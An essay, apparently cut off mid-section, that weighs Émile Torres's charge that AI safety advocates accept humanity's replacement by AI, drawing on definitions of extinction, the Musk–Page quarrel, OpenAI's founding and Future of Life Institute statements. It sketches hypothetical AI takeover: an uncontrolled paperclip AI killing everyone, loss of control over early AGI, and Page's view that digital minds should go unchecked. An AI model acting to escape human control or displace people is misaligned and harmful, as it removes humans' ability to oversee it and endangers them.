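# AI safety advocates' documented opposition to human replacement by AI

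## What is the charge, and what would count as evidence against it?

AI safety advocates think that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, up to the death of everyone on Earth, and try to prevent one through research, regulation or public campaigning. They worry chiefly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match humans at most mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. The technical side of their work, called alignment, is making AI systems pursue the goals their makers or users intend. Estimates of the danger differ widely. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance that unaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe, which includes but is not limited to extinction, at about one in ten within a hundred years. Eliezer Yudkowsky, among the most pessimistic writers on the subject, puts the chance of annihilation above 95%.

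Both figures come from *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025), a paper by one of the advocates' harshest critics. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction, doubts that AI will kill everyone. Since 2023, Torres has accused many of the AI safety advocates who warn of this outcome of not valuing the survival of the human species for its own sake and of being willing to accept its replacement by superior beings (the "anti-human charge"). If the charge is right, people who agree with these warnings about "human extinction" have misunderstood them.

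The charge starts from an overlap between the fear of AI and an older movement, transhumanism. Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology by stopping ageing, thinking faster and perhaps uploading their minds to computers. The end result would be the posthuman, a being descended from humans or created by them, but so different that it no longer counts as *Homo sapiens*. *AI and the threat of "human extinction"* (Torres, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls present human nature "a half-baked beginning". Bostrom also wrote *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller on how a machine might turn on its makers, so transhumanism and the fear of AI share at least one founding author.

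Successionism is a newer word for the view that it would be good, or at least acceptable, for AI to replace humanity. At least one later critic of the view credits the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch with the name, which is consistent with his offering it "for lack of a better term" in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024). His definition is narrower than the one now in use. He defines a successionist as someone who foresees that machines will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepts it. He says people accept it for different reasons. Some hate humanity for what it has done to the environment, some think of AI systems as humanity's children, and some have fallen in love with an AI system. Others would sacrifice humanity for a transhumanist future, or care more about the goals of their own tribe than about what happens to everyone else.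 Critch rejects all of these reasons, but he guesses, from conversations with hundreds of colleagues rather than a survey, that somewhere between 1% and 10% of AI developers are comfortable with successionism. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, Jan Kulveit drops the time limit and counts any ideology that presents replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable.

Some people are openly successionist. The roboticist Hans Moravec described himself in 1989 as someone who "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century", and the computer scientist Richard Sutton has said that people should not resist the succession to AI. Neither man became known for warning against AI, but the charge extends to people who did.

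### Torres's argument

Torres tells the story at most length in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* (2024) and most sharply for the news website Tech Policy Press, where Torres (2025), in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity*, speaks of "two linguistic tricks". Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Many people who warn of human extinction use "humanity" for *Homo sapiens* together with whatever posthuman descendants it may have, so long as these have the right properties, such as consciousness.
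2. What they fear is therefore final extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no successors. They do not fear terminal extinction, in which *Homo sapiens* dies out, whether or not it leaves successors.
3. The future they hope for has posthumans in charge, with *Homo sapiens* at the margin or gone.
4. So they have no objection to replacement as such. They object to one route to it, the route on which the successor is missing or worthless.

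The first premise has good documentary support, at least for some authors. Bostrom, in a 2013 article, defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill said in a 2021 paper that they would use "human" for *Homo sapiens* and for any descendants of at least comparable moral status, including non-biological ones and those of a different species. Both are leading defenders of longtermism, the view that the long-run future should weigh very heavily in what people do now. "Trick" is a harsh word for a definition that its users state openly, and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns finds in *'Humanity'* that philosophers use the term in many ways, with no clear agreement. But Torres has a point about other readers, because someone who sees a warning about extinction in a newspaper doesn't have the definition in front of them.

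For the third premise, Torres relies heavily on Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that preserving humanity forever as it is now might "squander our legacy", and that flourishing fully would likely involve becoming something beyond today's humanity. Ord is objecting there to a permanent ban on change. Torres adds the claim that posthumans, once they exist, would push *Homo sapiens* aside, arguing that nobody would keep an inferior species around when a better one is available. Ord may or may not believe that, but the quoted passage does not imply it. In the earlier 2023 essay, Torres had allowed that the two might coexist, though only with *Homo sapiens* kept like pets as "legacy humans".

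### One extinction, three endings

Three scenarios show how much the definitions matter. In each, the last member of *Homo sapiens* dies next year. In the first, a pathogen kills everyone and nothing takes their place. In the second, everyone also dies, but humans have already built a population of conscious digital minds, with a moral status at least equal to their own, and these carry on. In the third, which AI safety advocates talk about most, a badly designed AI with the sole goal of making paperclips kills everyone for their atoms and goes on making paperclips, feeling nothing.

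Torres's third term, normative extinction, covers this last case. It means that humans have successors, but the successors lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. The table shows whether "extinction" has occurred in each version, first on Torres's three terms and then on three meanings of "humanity". For the three meanings, it uses the minimal definition in Torres's Canadian Journal of Bioethics paper, under which extinction has occurred if "humanity" had members at one time and has none at some later time.

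| What counts as extinction | No successors | Conscious posthuman successors | Unconscious paperclip-making AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Final extinction | Yes | No | No |
| Normative extinction | No | No | Yes |
| End of "humanity" as *Homo sapiens* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| End of "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life (Bostrom) | Yes | No | No |
| End of "humanity" including descendants of comparable moral status (Greaves and MacAskill) | Yes | No | Yes |

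The middle column illustrates the charge. *Homo sapiens* is gone and every living person has died, but under two published definitions of "humanity" this is not human extinction.

The right-hand column raises a problem for both Bostrom and Torres. Read literally, Bostrom's definition counts the paperclip machine as a member of humanity, which Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, can hardly have wanted. Torres's short version of the argument fails on the same case. Torres writes in the Tech Policy Press essay that people of this persuasion care only about final extinction. But an AI that kills everyone and outlives them is a successor, so this is not final extinction, yet it is exactly what AI safety advocates worry about. The 2023 essay included normative extinction, which covers this case, but the 2025 essay leaves it out. The second premise should therefore be that advocates fear final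 *or normative* extinction. This change strengthens the argument, because it then explains why someone content with replacement would still campaign against dangerous AI.

### Does the conclusion follow?

The definitions alone do not establish the charge. There are three outcomes to compare: *Homo sapiens* survives, worthy posthumans replace it, or nothing is left. Someone who uses "humanity" in the broad sense, and who calls only the last of these human extinction, has shown that they prefer replacement to nothing. They may still prefer survival to replacement, and the charge is true only if they rank replacement as equal to survival or better.

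Some people do make the further claim. The philosopher Derek Shiller has argued that artificial creatures might one day live better lives on finite resources than humans do, and that humans should then engineer their own extinction to make room for them. This explicitly ranks replacement above survival. By contrast, Andrea Lavazza and Murilo Vilaça, in a 2024 paper, supposed that extinction was already imminent and irreversible and asked what sort of silicon successor might carry on some of what was valuable in human beings. This ranks replacement only above leaving nothing behind. Torres cites their paper and objects to the "digital eugenics" it explores. In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments* (2026), Vilaça protests that neither he nor Lavazza ever proposed doing away with biology. He is defending his own work, but he is right to distinguish their question from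 a proposal to replace humans.

The journal paper is more useful for this question than the essays because it separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. It sorts opinion into three families. Equivalence views hold that extinction is bad only insofar as the process causes suffering and early death, so there would be nothing bad about humanity dying out because everyone freely chose not to have children. Further-loss views hold that the state of being extinct is also bad, because future art, science, friendship and happiness would never exist. In the best-known version, the philosopher Derek Parfit held that the difference between 99% and 100% of people dying is much greater than the difference between peace and 99% dying. Pro-extinctionist views hold that being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, for example because life contains so much misery or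 because humans wreck the biosphere. Most pro-extinctionists still condemn killing anyone to bring extinction about.

An equivalence theorist judges the first two endings equally bad because the same deaths occur in both. For a further-loss theorist who counts digital people, the empty world may be incomparably worse, since longtermists estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> or more such people could one day live. Eight billion deaths look small by comparison, and Peter Singer, Nick Beckstead and Matthew Wage wrote in 2013 that those deaths would be "by far, not the worst thing about human extinction". That statement is the most damaging evidence Torres cites, more damaging than any definition. But Torres grants that someone who uses the broad definition may still call the destruction of *Homo sapiens* by a worthy successor a horrible catastrophe, closer to genocide than to the end of humanity.

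Torres states the conclusion more firmly in the Tech Policy Press essay than in the journal paper. In a footnote to the paper, published on 7 July 2025, Torres writes that "one might wish to classify" versions of transhumanism, longtermism and similar ideologies as pro-extinctionist because of how they use the word "human". In the essay, published four days later, Torres calls such views "overtly pro-extinctionist". The people named as examples in the essay are mostly investors, executives and enthusiasts, including Larry Page, the Google co-founder who calls digital life the desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and Daniel Faggella, who organises symposia on AI successors. Yudkowsky is the only one whose main work is warning about AI. The charge against safety advocates as a group therefore rests on the four-step argument and very little on the essay's examples.

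In the journal paper, Torres identifies as an equivalence theorist "with some qualifications", and a footnote adds sympathy for arguments of all three kinds. Equivalence theorists don't value the survival of the species for its own sake either, so half of the anti-human charge, as usually worded, would also apply to Torres. Torres's actual demand is in the Truthdig essay, where Torres writes that true humanists oppose any posthuman being that would replace or marginalise *Homo sapiens* "within the next few centuries or millennia". The part of the charge worth testing is therefore the acceptance of replacement.

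The charge often comes with a broader thesis. In 2024 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru published a paper on what they call the TESCREAL bundle, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism (an early, libertarian branch of transhumanism), singularitarianism (the expectation that machine intelligence will soon transform everything), cosmism (which looks to a future of merged minds and machines in space), rationalism (the online movement around Yudkowsky), effective altruism (the attempt to do the most good by evidence and calculation) and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace the drive to build AGI to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, and argue that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps the builders evade accountability. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead. Proof that an advocate wants *Homo sapiens* to last forever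 would not answer this thesis, which concerns where the ambition to build AGI came from and whom it harms.

The bundle also raises the question of whom the charge covers. The organisation Globaia, in its summary of the paper, cautions that not everyone associated with the seven ideologies believes all the views in them. Vilaça accuses Torres of the fallacy of composition, of inferring what a class believes from what some of its members believe, and complains that the journal paper treats two texts by Bostrom as representative of transhumanists in general. The complaint is fair as far as it goes, but it also applies to evidence against the charge, because one safety advocate's hatred of the idea of AI successors does not show that other advocates share it.

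### Four things to oppose, and three ways of opposing them

"Replacement" covers several events, and a person can oppose some of them while welcoming others.

The plainest form of replacement is an uncontrolled AI that kills everyone soon. Nearly everybody opposes this, including most people who think the world would be better without humans. Torres uses the term "consensus view" for the idea that extinction is bad at least insofar as it brings suffering or involuntary early death. So a person's opposition to this scenario is almost no evidence about the rest of their views.

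People could also build an AI successor on purpose. The standard example is Faggella's "worthy successor," an AI so capable and morally valuable that one would prefer that it, not humanity, determine the future. Someone can fear an accidental replacement while hoping for a deliberate one, and may even fear the accident because it would ruin the chance of the deliberate one. Torres makes roughly this charge against Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares.

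Gradual replacement through chosen enhancement or mind uploading is different because nobody need die early. Torres imagines genetic engineering that produces a new species over one or two generations, after which the remaining *Homo sapiens* die out. That is terminal extinction, though some would see it as ordinary change within a family. People can also want such enhancement without wanting AI successors. The investor Peter Thiel, who is not a safety advocate, wants radically transformed, immortal bodies, but he would rather keep his own body than become a program and, as far as Torres can tell, does not want autonomous AIs to take over from people. The dispute over uploading is about whether the uploaded mind is the same person, who has therefore survived, or only a copy. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci maintains that it is a copy, which would make uploading a form of suicide.

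The last concern is the displacement of living people without their consent, which can happen without a massacre or a rogue machine. Critch fears a process he calls industrial dehumanization, in which companies automate mining, freight, construction and manufacturing until machines can sustain an economy that does not need people, and pollution, resource depletion or war then kills them. He puts the chance of extinction from loss of control over an early AGI at about 35%, and adds another 50% for this slower route. He expects a small minority of humans to consent to it and the rest to have no say. Alignment in the narrow sense does not help, because the machines might be obeying owners who do not mind this outcome.

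People also oppose these things in different ways. They differ on whether they would still object if the successor were conscious, kind and happier than people are, and on whether they would if humanity, after due reflection, chose to hand over.

Someone who opposes the replacement of humans by AI on principle would reject it however good the successor was, and even if humanity chose it. Someone who opposes a bad successor rejects replacement because the AI likely to result would lack what makes life valuable. That person would accept a good enough successor, but may sincerely campaign for decades against every AI anyone is in a position to build. Someone who opposes replacement without consent would reject even an excellent successor unless humanity freely chose it after due reflection. One person can mix these positions, for instance by ruling out AI successors on principle while leaving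 enhancement to individual choice.

### What a warning would have to contain

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Geoffrey Hinton signed it. The statement doesn't specify whose extinction, or show what the signatories would think of a good successor. All three kinds of opponent could sincerely sign it, but so could a successionist who thinks today's AI is not yet fit to succeed humanity, so neither this statement nor any number of similar ones can answer the charge.

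It cannot prove the charge either. Torres concedes that not all the signatories hold the TESCREAL worldview, and argues instead from the ideas behind the statement and the Center's funding. Torres says at least 90% of that funding comes from the TESCREAL community. The ideas and the funding are reasons to ask the signatories what they meant, but they do not establish it.

More exact wording could count as evidence against the charge. It would have to refer to *Homo sapiens*, or to people now alive and their children, because the meaning of "humanity" is in dispute. It would also have to address the favourable case, since someone who objects only to a monstrous runaway AI has not said whether a good successor would be acceptable. "No AI should replace *Homo sapiens*, however wise or happy it may be" would express opposition on principle to an AI successor, though it would leave uploading and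 genetic enhancement open. "AI must not replace us unless we choose it" makes consent the condition, but doesn't specify who "we" are or how many must agree. "We must not hand the future to a machine that cares about nothing we value" sounds just as fierce, yet a believer in worthy successors could agree with it. The time span matters too. Torres's test covers centuries or millennia, so a call to wait twenty years would not meet it, but a statement could meet it without promising that the species will stay unchanged for a million years.

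A statement opposing human replacement has to be consistent with the speaker's other goals. Elon Musk wrote in late 2023 that "the real battle is between the extinctionists and the humanists", and counted himself among the humanists. Torres rejects this because Musk's company Neuralink aims to merge human brains with AI. On Torres's reading, Musk worries only about *what* will replace people. It is debatable whether brain implants would lead to replacement at all, but Torres is right to compare Musk's statement with his other goals. The same applies to anyone who declares loyalty to the species, so their hopes for enhancement, uploading and the far future also count as evidence.

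## Was OpenAI founded in reaction to a readiness to see humans replaced?

Musk's account of OpenAI's founding would make him an opponent of human replacement long before his 2023 post. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, with Musk as a co-founder and major donor. He says it grew out of an argument with Google's Larry Page, then a close friend. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist,'" he told a federal court in Oakland on 28 April 2026 (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). The word, usually spelled "speciesist" and modelled on "racist", normally describes people who discount an animal's interests because of its species. Page seems to have used it to accuse Musk of discounting the interests of machines.

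If Musk is right, OpenAI exists because one of its founders would not accept AI successors, and critics such as Torres would have to explain that. This holds only if Musk is right about both what Page was defending and what their argument led to.

### The quarrel

The fullest early account is by Max Tegmark, who was there. He is an MIT physicist and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) describes a party that Musk and his wife, Talulah Riley, gave in Napa Valley, California, on 18 July 2015. Over dinner, Tegmark, Page and their wives discussed whether machines would necessarily be conscious, a question Page thought a red herring. Later, after cocktails, Page and Musk argued about AI into the early hours, while a growing circle of guests watched and joined in.

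Page saw digital life as the stage that cosmic evolution would naturally reach next, and he welcomed it. He was almost certain that things would turn out well so long as people left digital minds free instead of holding them back or enslaving them. He thought life should spread through the galaxy and could only do so in digital form. He worried that paranoia about AI would delay this, or that the military would take over AI. Musk kept asking him for details, such as why he was so confident that digital life wouldn't destroy everything people care about. At times Page called Musk "specieist", which Tegmark explains as treating some life forms as inferior just because they are silicon-based.

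Tegmark was not neutral, because Musk had given his institute $10 million that January. But Tegmark writes about Page with affection, and he published while Page still ran Alphabet, Google's parent company, and could easily have contradicted him.

Three later versions differ from his. The first is by Walter Isaacson, who followed Musk for three years and published a biography of him in September 2023. Time printed his account of the quarrel, which also appeared as *The control key* (2023). That December, *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) retold the story in The New York Times, which had interviewed more than 80 people, including two guests at the party. The third is Musk's testimony, which a reporter in the courtroom wrote down for The Ringer's *Elon Musk Takes the Stand for … Uh, Humanity?* (2026).

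| Account | Place and date of the quarrel | Page's position | Musk's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tegmark | Musk's party in Napa Valley, 18 July 2015 | Digital life is the desirable next step, and the outcome is almost certain to be good | Why be so sure it won't destroy everything people care about? |
| Isaacson, in Time | Musk's birthday party, 2013 | Machines that surpass humans are the next stage of evolution, and a machine's consciousness would be just as valuable | Human consciousness is a precious flicker of light; "I am pro-human" |
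| Metz and colleagues | Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley, July 2015 | Humans will merge with machines, many kinds of intelligence will compete, and the best will win | The machines will destroy humanity |
| Musk's testimony, in The Ringer | Page's home | If AI wiped out all the humans, that would be fine as long as AI survived | "That's insane" |

The later date has better support. Tegmark gives the exact day, and the newspaper talked to guests. Isaacson was not there in either year, and his story depends on the earlier date, because it uses the quarrel to explain why Musk tried to stop Google from buying the London laboratory DeepMind at the end of 2013. Still, both dates could be right. According to *How Elon Musk lost a friend over AI* (Thier, 2023), Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in April 2023 that he used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk to him about AI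 safety late into the night, so Page may have used the word more than once. Other writers have since blended the accounts. The Observer, for instance, moves Isaacson's dialogue to the 2015 party.

Musk's testimony is the only account in which Page accepts that humans might all die. That would be successionism in its plainest form, but the evidence for it is Musk's memory of a private conversation more than ten years old, offered in support of his own lawsuit. Musk's complaint in his 2023 interviews was milder. He told Carlson that he did not think Page was "taking AI safety seriously enough", and he told CNBC that Page was "quite cavalier" about the danger.

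In Tegmark's account, Page could have expected humans to do well. Tegmark classes him as a "digital utopian", his name for people who think that human-level AI is virtually certain to be good for humanity. Someone can want digital minds to fill the galaxy, and object to ranking them below biological ones, without wanting or expecting humans to disappear. But Page does appear to have rejected any attempt to keep digital minds under control, even as a friend kept asking what would happen if he was wrong, which shows at least a readiness to risk humans being replaced.

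His dinner-table remark about consciousness is harder to interpret. He may have meant that advanced machines would obviously be conscious, or that it wouldn't matter if they weren't, in which case even a successor that felt nothing might satisfy him. In Isaacson's version, however, he defends machines by arguing that their consciousness would be as valuable as ours.

Page seems never to have replied in public. Press reports of the trial list Musk, Altman and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever among the witnesses, but not Page.

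The accounts also differ on what Musk opposed. The question Tegmark remembers expresses opposition to a bad successor, since a digital species that preserved everything people care about would address his concern. "I am pro-human", in Isaacson's version, is closer to opposition on principle, but the remark about the flicker of consciousness in the same conversation is not, because a conscious machine could preserve it. In court Musk asked only about AI killing everybody, which nearly everyone opposes. Even if every word in these accounts is accurate, they don't establish that Musk would reject a good successor.

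### The trial

In 2024, Musk sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. He accused them of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, which he had funded, by building a profit-making business on top of it. The story about Page was meant to show the jury why he had funded it. William Savitt, a lawyer for OpenAI, argued that Musk sued because he had wanted control of the company, had failed to get it, and now owned a competitor, xAI.

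Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence," according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2026). Seetharaman, Bensinger and colleagues reported for Reuters that she also limited what an expert witness could say about extinction and told Musk's lawyer it was "ironic" that his client was building a company in the same field.

The case was not decided on Musk's motives, although Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) suggested early in the trial that the outcome might depend on them. On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors, whose verdict was advisory, unanimously found that he had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, and Musk called the ruling a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against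 OpenAI*. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that the jurors stopped at the first question on the verdict form. They did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or why Musk had helped to start it. His sworn account carries a little more weight than an interview would, but no court has found it to be true.

### What the founders wrote at the time

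Documents from 2015 fit poorly with Musk's account, chiefly because of their dates. On 25 May, eight weeks before the party in Napa Valley, Altman sent Musk an email that later became public through the litigation. He wrote that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a Manhattan Project for AI, run so that the technology would belong to the world through some kind of nonprofit. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation. On 24 June Altman sent a fuller plan, and Musk agreed to all of it. The laboratory would create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals, with safety as a first-class requirement.

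So if the quarrel took place in July 2015, the plan for OpenAI came before it. Musk also testified that "I came up with the idea, the name", as Aaj TV's *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* reports, but the first written proposal among the published emails is Altman's. A quarrel in July could still have made Musk more determined, and both his money and his recruitment of Sutskever, one of Google's best researchers, mattered. A quarrel in 2013 could have had more influence, by making Musk receptive when Altman wrote to him. But two years is a long delay, and in that version Musk first responded by trying to keep DeepMind away from Google.

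Musk distrusted Page before the party. Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, published in May 2015, already described him as fearing that Page was naively working on "the end of mankind and some evil AI", in words that Thier quotes. In Vance's book, Page might build something terrible by mistake, whereas in the testimony he would not mind. Musk had also had the chance to hear the case for AI successors from others. In January 2015 he and Sutskever attended a Future of Life Institute conference on AI in Puerto Rico, where Tegmark reports that Sutton defended much the same view as Page, with equal passion.

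The remaining papers from 2015 concern safety and ownership. On 20 November Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the laboratory released any technology that might compromise "the safety of humanity". Musk replied about corporate structure, saying that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better. OpenAI (2024) published this exchange with a timeline of its dealings with Musk, which begins that November and is almost entirely about money and control. OpenAI wrote the timeline to defend itself against Musk's lawsuit, so the omission of Page proves little.

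OpenAI's founding announcement, of 11 December 2015, came closest to answering Page, although it did not mention him. Brockman and Sutskever wrote in it that AI should be "an extension of individual human wills" and that as many people as possible should share in it. Such an AI would be a tool, with a person still deciding what it does, which differs from the free digital minds Page wanted, whether or not anyone had the quarrel in mind. But the announcement did not rule anything out for the future, and Brockman and Sutskever's stated concern was that human-level AI could do great damage if people built or used it incorrectly.

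Altman had already discussed replacement publicly in February 2015, in a blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He added that evolution would continue and humans might disappear if they were no longer the fittest species, which was in some sense the system working as designed. But as a human, programmed to survive and reproduce, he wrote, "I feel we should fight it". The post is better evidence than the story about Page because it predates the founding, is in the founder's own words, and rejects replacement whether or not the successor is bad. Altman doesn't argue that human survival is objectively better. He sides with humans because he is one, which is more or less what Page accused Musk of doing.

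### Fear of replacement or fear of Google?

Musk would probably not separate the fear that AI will replace people from the fear that one company will control it. He told DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry", partly because of Larry Page's views. But the fears call for different remedies. Founding a second company can address the fear of one company's control, while the fear of replacement is a reason to stop anyone from building an AI capable of it.

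The founders decided to start a second laboratory, which Musk told CNBC in 2023 was meant to be "the opposite of Google", an open-source nonprofit. He told Carlson that OpenAI had turned a "unipolar world", in which Google had about three-quarters of the talent, into a bipolar one. His emails from the time fit that explanation. In February 2016 he warned his co-founders that DeepMind's chances of success were growing every year and that it was better to overestimate competitors than underestimate them. In another email that month he objected to DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world" philosophy. That phrase could equally describe an AI that displaces humanity or a company whose AI gives it power over everybody else.

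The other founders spoke mainly about which people would control AGI. "We didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person," Altman testified, "no matter how good their intents are," as Fortune (2026) reports. He recalled a "hair-raising moment" when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control of OpenAI after his death, and Musk suggested that it might pass to his children. Brockman and Sutskever had made the same point to Musk in September 2017, while negotiating over who would run a for-profit OpenAI. They wrote that they shared his fear that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore a bad idea to adopt a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

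These statements are not entirely disinterested either. Altman was a defendant when he testified, and the witnesses and published emails mostly deal with control because the legal dispute was about control. Nobody had much reason to submit an email about the moral status of digital minds. On the current record, fear that AI might destroy humanity and fear that Google would own it both helped bring about OpenAI. Musk's rejection of Page's hopes for digital life may have strengthened both fears in him, but apart from his own statements, nothing shows that this rejection was the reason OpenAI was founded.

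### What the founders said and did afterwards

In December 2017 Altman published another blog post, *The Merge*, which considerably weakens the episode as an answer to the critics. He wrote that superhuman AI, genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces were all going to happen unless humanity destroyed itself first. He guessed that people could either be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade into a side branch of evolution, or find a way to merge with the machines. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the operating system.) He thought a merge was probably the best case, because two species that both want to dominate the planet would come into conflict.

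Altman still opposes one kind of replacement here, since he doesn't want humans to fade away. But he no longer considers a future in which unaltered humans stay in charge, and a merge that went far enough would produce the posthumans that Torres objects to. It would also be close to what Page expected, at least in the newspaper's version of the quarrel. Altman would probably answer that he was describing what was possible, not what he would prefer. That is a fair distinction, but Kulveit's definition of successionism includes ideologies that present replacement as inevitable, and *The Merge* at least partly fits that description.

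Musk used the image of the bootloader before Altman did. In August 2014 he posted that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but added that this outcome was looking increasingly probable. He was clearly dismayed, though critics sometimes cite the phrase as if he were in favour. When he repeated the image in 2025 he left out the hope, but his prediction was still gloomy and doesn't show that he wanted humans to be replaced.

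Some of Musk's testimony should trouble anyone who relies on him as an opponent of human replacement. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he compared a future AI to a "very smart child" whose parents can't control it once it has grown up, but can teach it to be honest and good. Critch noticed that successionists are fond of the same comparison, and Moravec called his 1988 book *Mind Children*. Musk was arguing for good values in AI, not for replacing humans, but parents do expect their children to succeed them. He also described Neuralink's purpose as "AI-human symbiosis", which amounts to merging humans with AI.

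Musk testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from people who want to make money from it, and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company. OpenAI set out to build AGI almost from the start. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that with enough funding they had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He wanted to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". By June 2025 Altman was describing OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company" before anything else.

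None of this proves that the founders were insincere. A person can sincerely oppose human replacement and still want to build superintelligence first because they think somebody will build it anyway. Altman gave that reason in his May 2015 email. But any AI company could give the same reason. DeepMind could cite OpenAI, and xAI could cite both. If human replacement is a real danger of superintelligence, a founder who opposed replacement has added two companies to the race to build it, and his opposition has not obviously made anybody safer.

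### From one founder to a movement

Even if Musk's account is correct in every detail, it explains the motive of only one founder, who left OpenAI in 2018 and has fought it in court since 2024. The other founders, and the thousands of people who joined later, had their own reasons. An organisation can also keep its mission after the original motive is gone, or change its mission without announcing it. OpenAI still describes its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", but the phrase leaves open who belongs to humanity, which is the point in dispute.

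OpenAI's founding is even weaker evidence about AI safety advocates in general. Many of them regard OpenAI as part of the problem, and Musk is hardly a typical member of the movement. Torres doesn't claim that everyone who warns about AI is content with a superior successor, so Musk's example doesn't refute Torres's argument. Tegmark remarks that Page "seemed outnumbered" by the pool, which suggests that several bystanders took Musk's side, but they were Musk's guests.

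The quarrel is more useful for dating safety advocates' objections to replacement. Torres began to press the anti-human charge in 2023, six years after Tegmark's description of the argument was published and eight years after Altman's post about fighting replacement. People who feared AI had therefore met the case for digital successors, and some had argued against it, long before any critic accused them of sympathising with it, so their objections can't have been a public-relations response to Torres. But as far as Tegmark records, nobody that night asked Musk whether he would still object to digital life if it destroyed nothing that people care about.

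## What have the Future of Life Institute and the large joint statements said about replacing humans?

When Tegmark watched Page and Musk argue, he was already running the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which has since collected more than 100,000 signatures for open letters about AI. He founded it in 2014 with the investor Jaan Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark, according to *Future of Life Institute*, a reference page on the effective altruism site EA Forum. All five are still on the board, according to FLI's *Our people* page, with Tegmark as chair and Aguirre as chief executive. FLI's joint statements have a fixed wording that anyone can check, unlike the argument between Page and Musk.

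Musk paid for FLI's first large project with a $10 million gift in January 2015 for research "aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity". FLI's *Finances* describes the result as the world's first academic grant programme in AI safety. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, made a far larger gift, which InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute* puts at $665.8 million. FLI says that Buterin attached no conditions and has no part in its decisions, and that it refuses money from AI companies, including Musk's. Musk's money is therefore a poor explanation for FLI's recent publications.

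FLI has also received money from effective altruists, including $1.9 million from the foundation Open Philanthropy. In its *Frequently Asked Questions*, FLI denies any affiliation with effective altruism or longtermism. This denial is only about affiliation, and someone can hold a longtermist view of posthumans without belonging to any group.

FLI writes on its *About us* page that it aims to steer technology "towards benefiting life", and in its FAQ that it aims to "advocate for a human future". The difference matters because Tegmark counts machines as possible forms of life. In his scheme, bacteria are Life 1.0, humans are Life 2.0, and Life 3.0 could redesign its body as well as its mind. A galaxy of happy digital minds might meet the first aim but would not obviously meet the second.

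### Five joint texts

FLI has published four joint texts that bear on replacement. The *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) lists 23 principles from a conference FLI held in California that January. The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* followed in March 2023, and the *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. A coalition of churches, unions, campaign groups and AI researchers finished the fourth text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, in New Orleans in January 2026 and published it that March. A separate organisation, the Center for AI Safety, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence on extinction, in May 2023.

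| Text | Who signed | What it asks for | When the restriction ends | Opposition to replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar principles, 2017 | 5,720 people, including Musk and Stephen Hawking | Human control of AI; superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity | It prohibits nothing outright | Without consent |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | 31,810 people, including Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak | No training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | After the pause, once people are confident that the effects will be good and the risks manageable | To a bad successor, and without consent |
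| Center for AI Safety's sentence, May 2023 | Scientists, public figures and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Making the risk of extinction a global priority | It prohibits nothing | None expressed |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | 71,390 or 134,015 people, from Steve Bannon to Prince Harry | A prohibition on developing superintelligence | Not before scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and controllable and the public strongly supports it | To a bad successor, and without consent |
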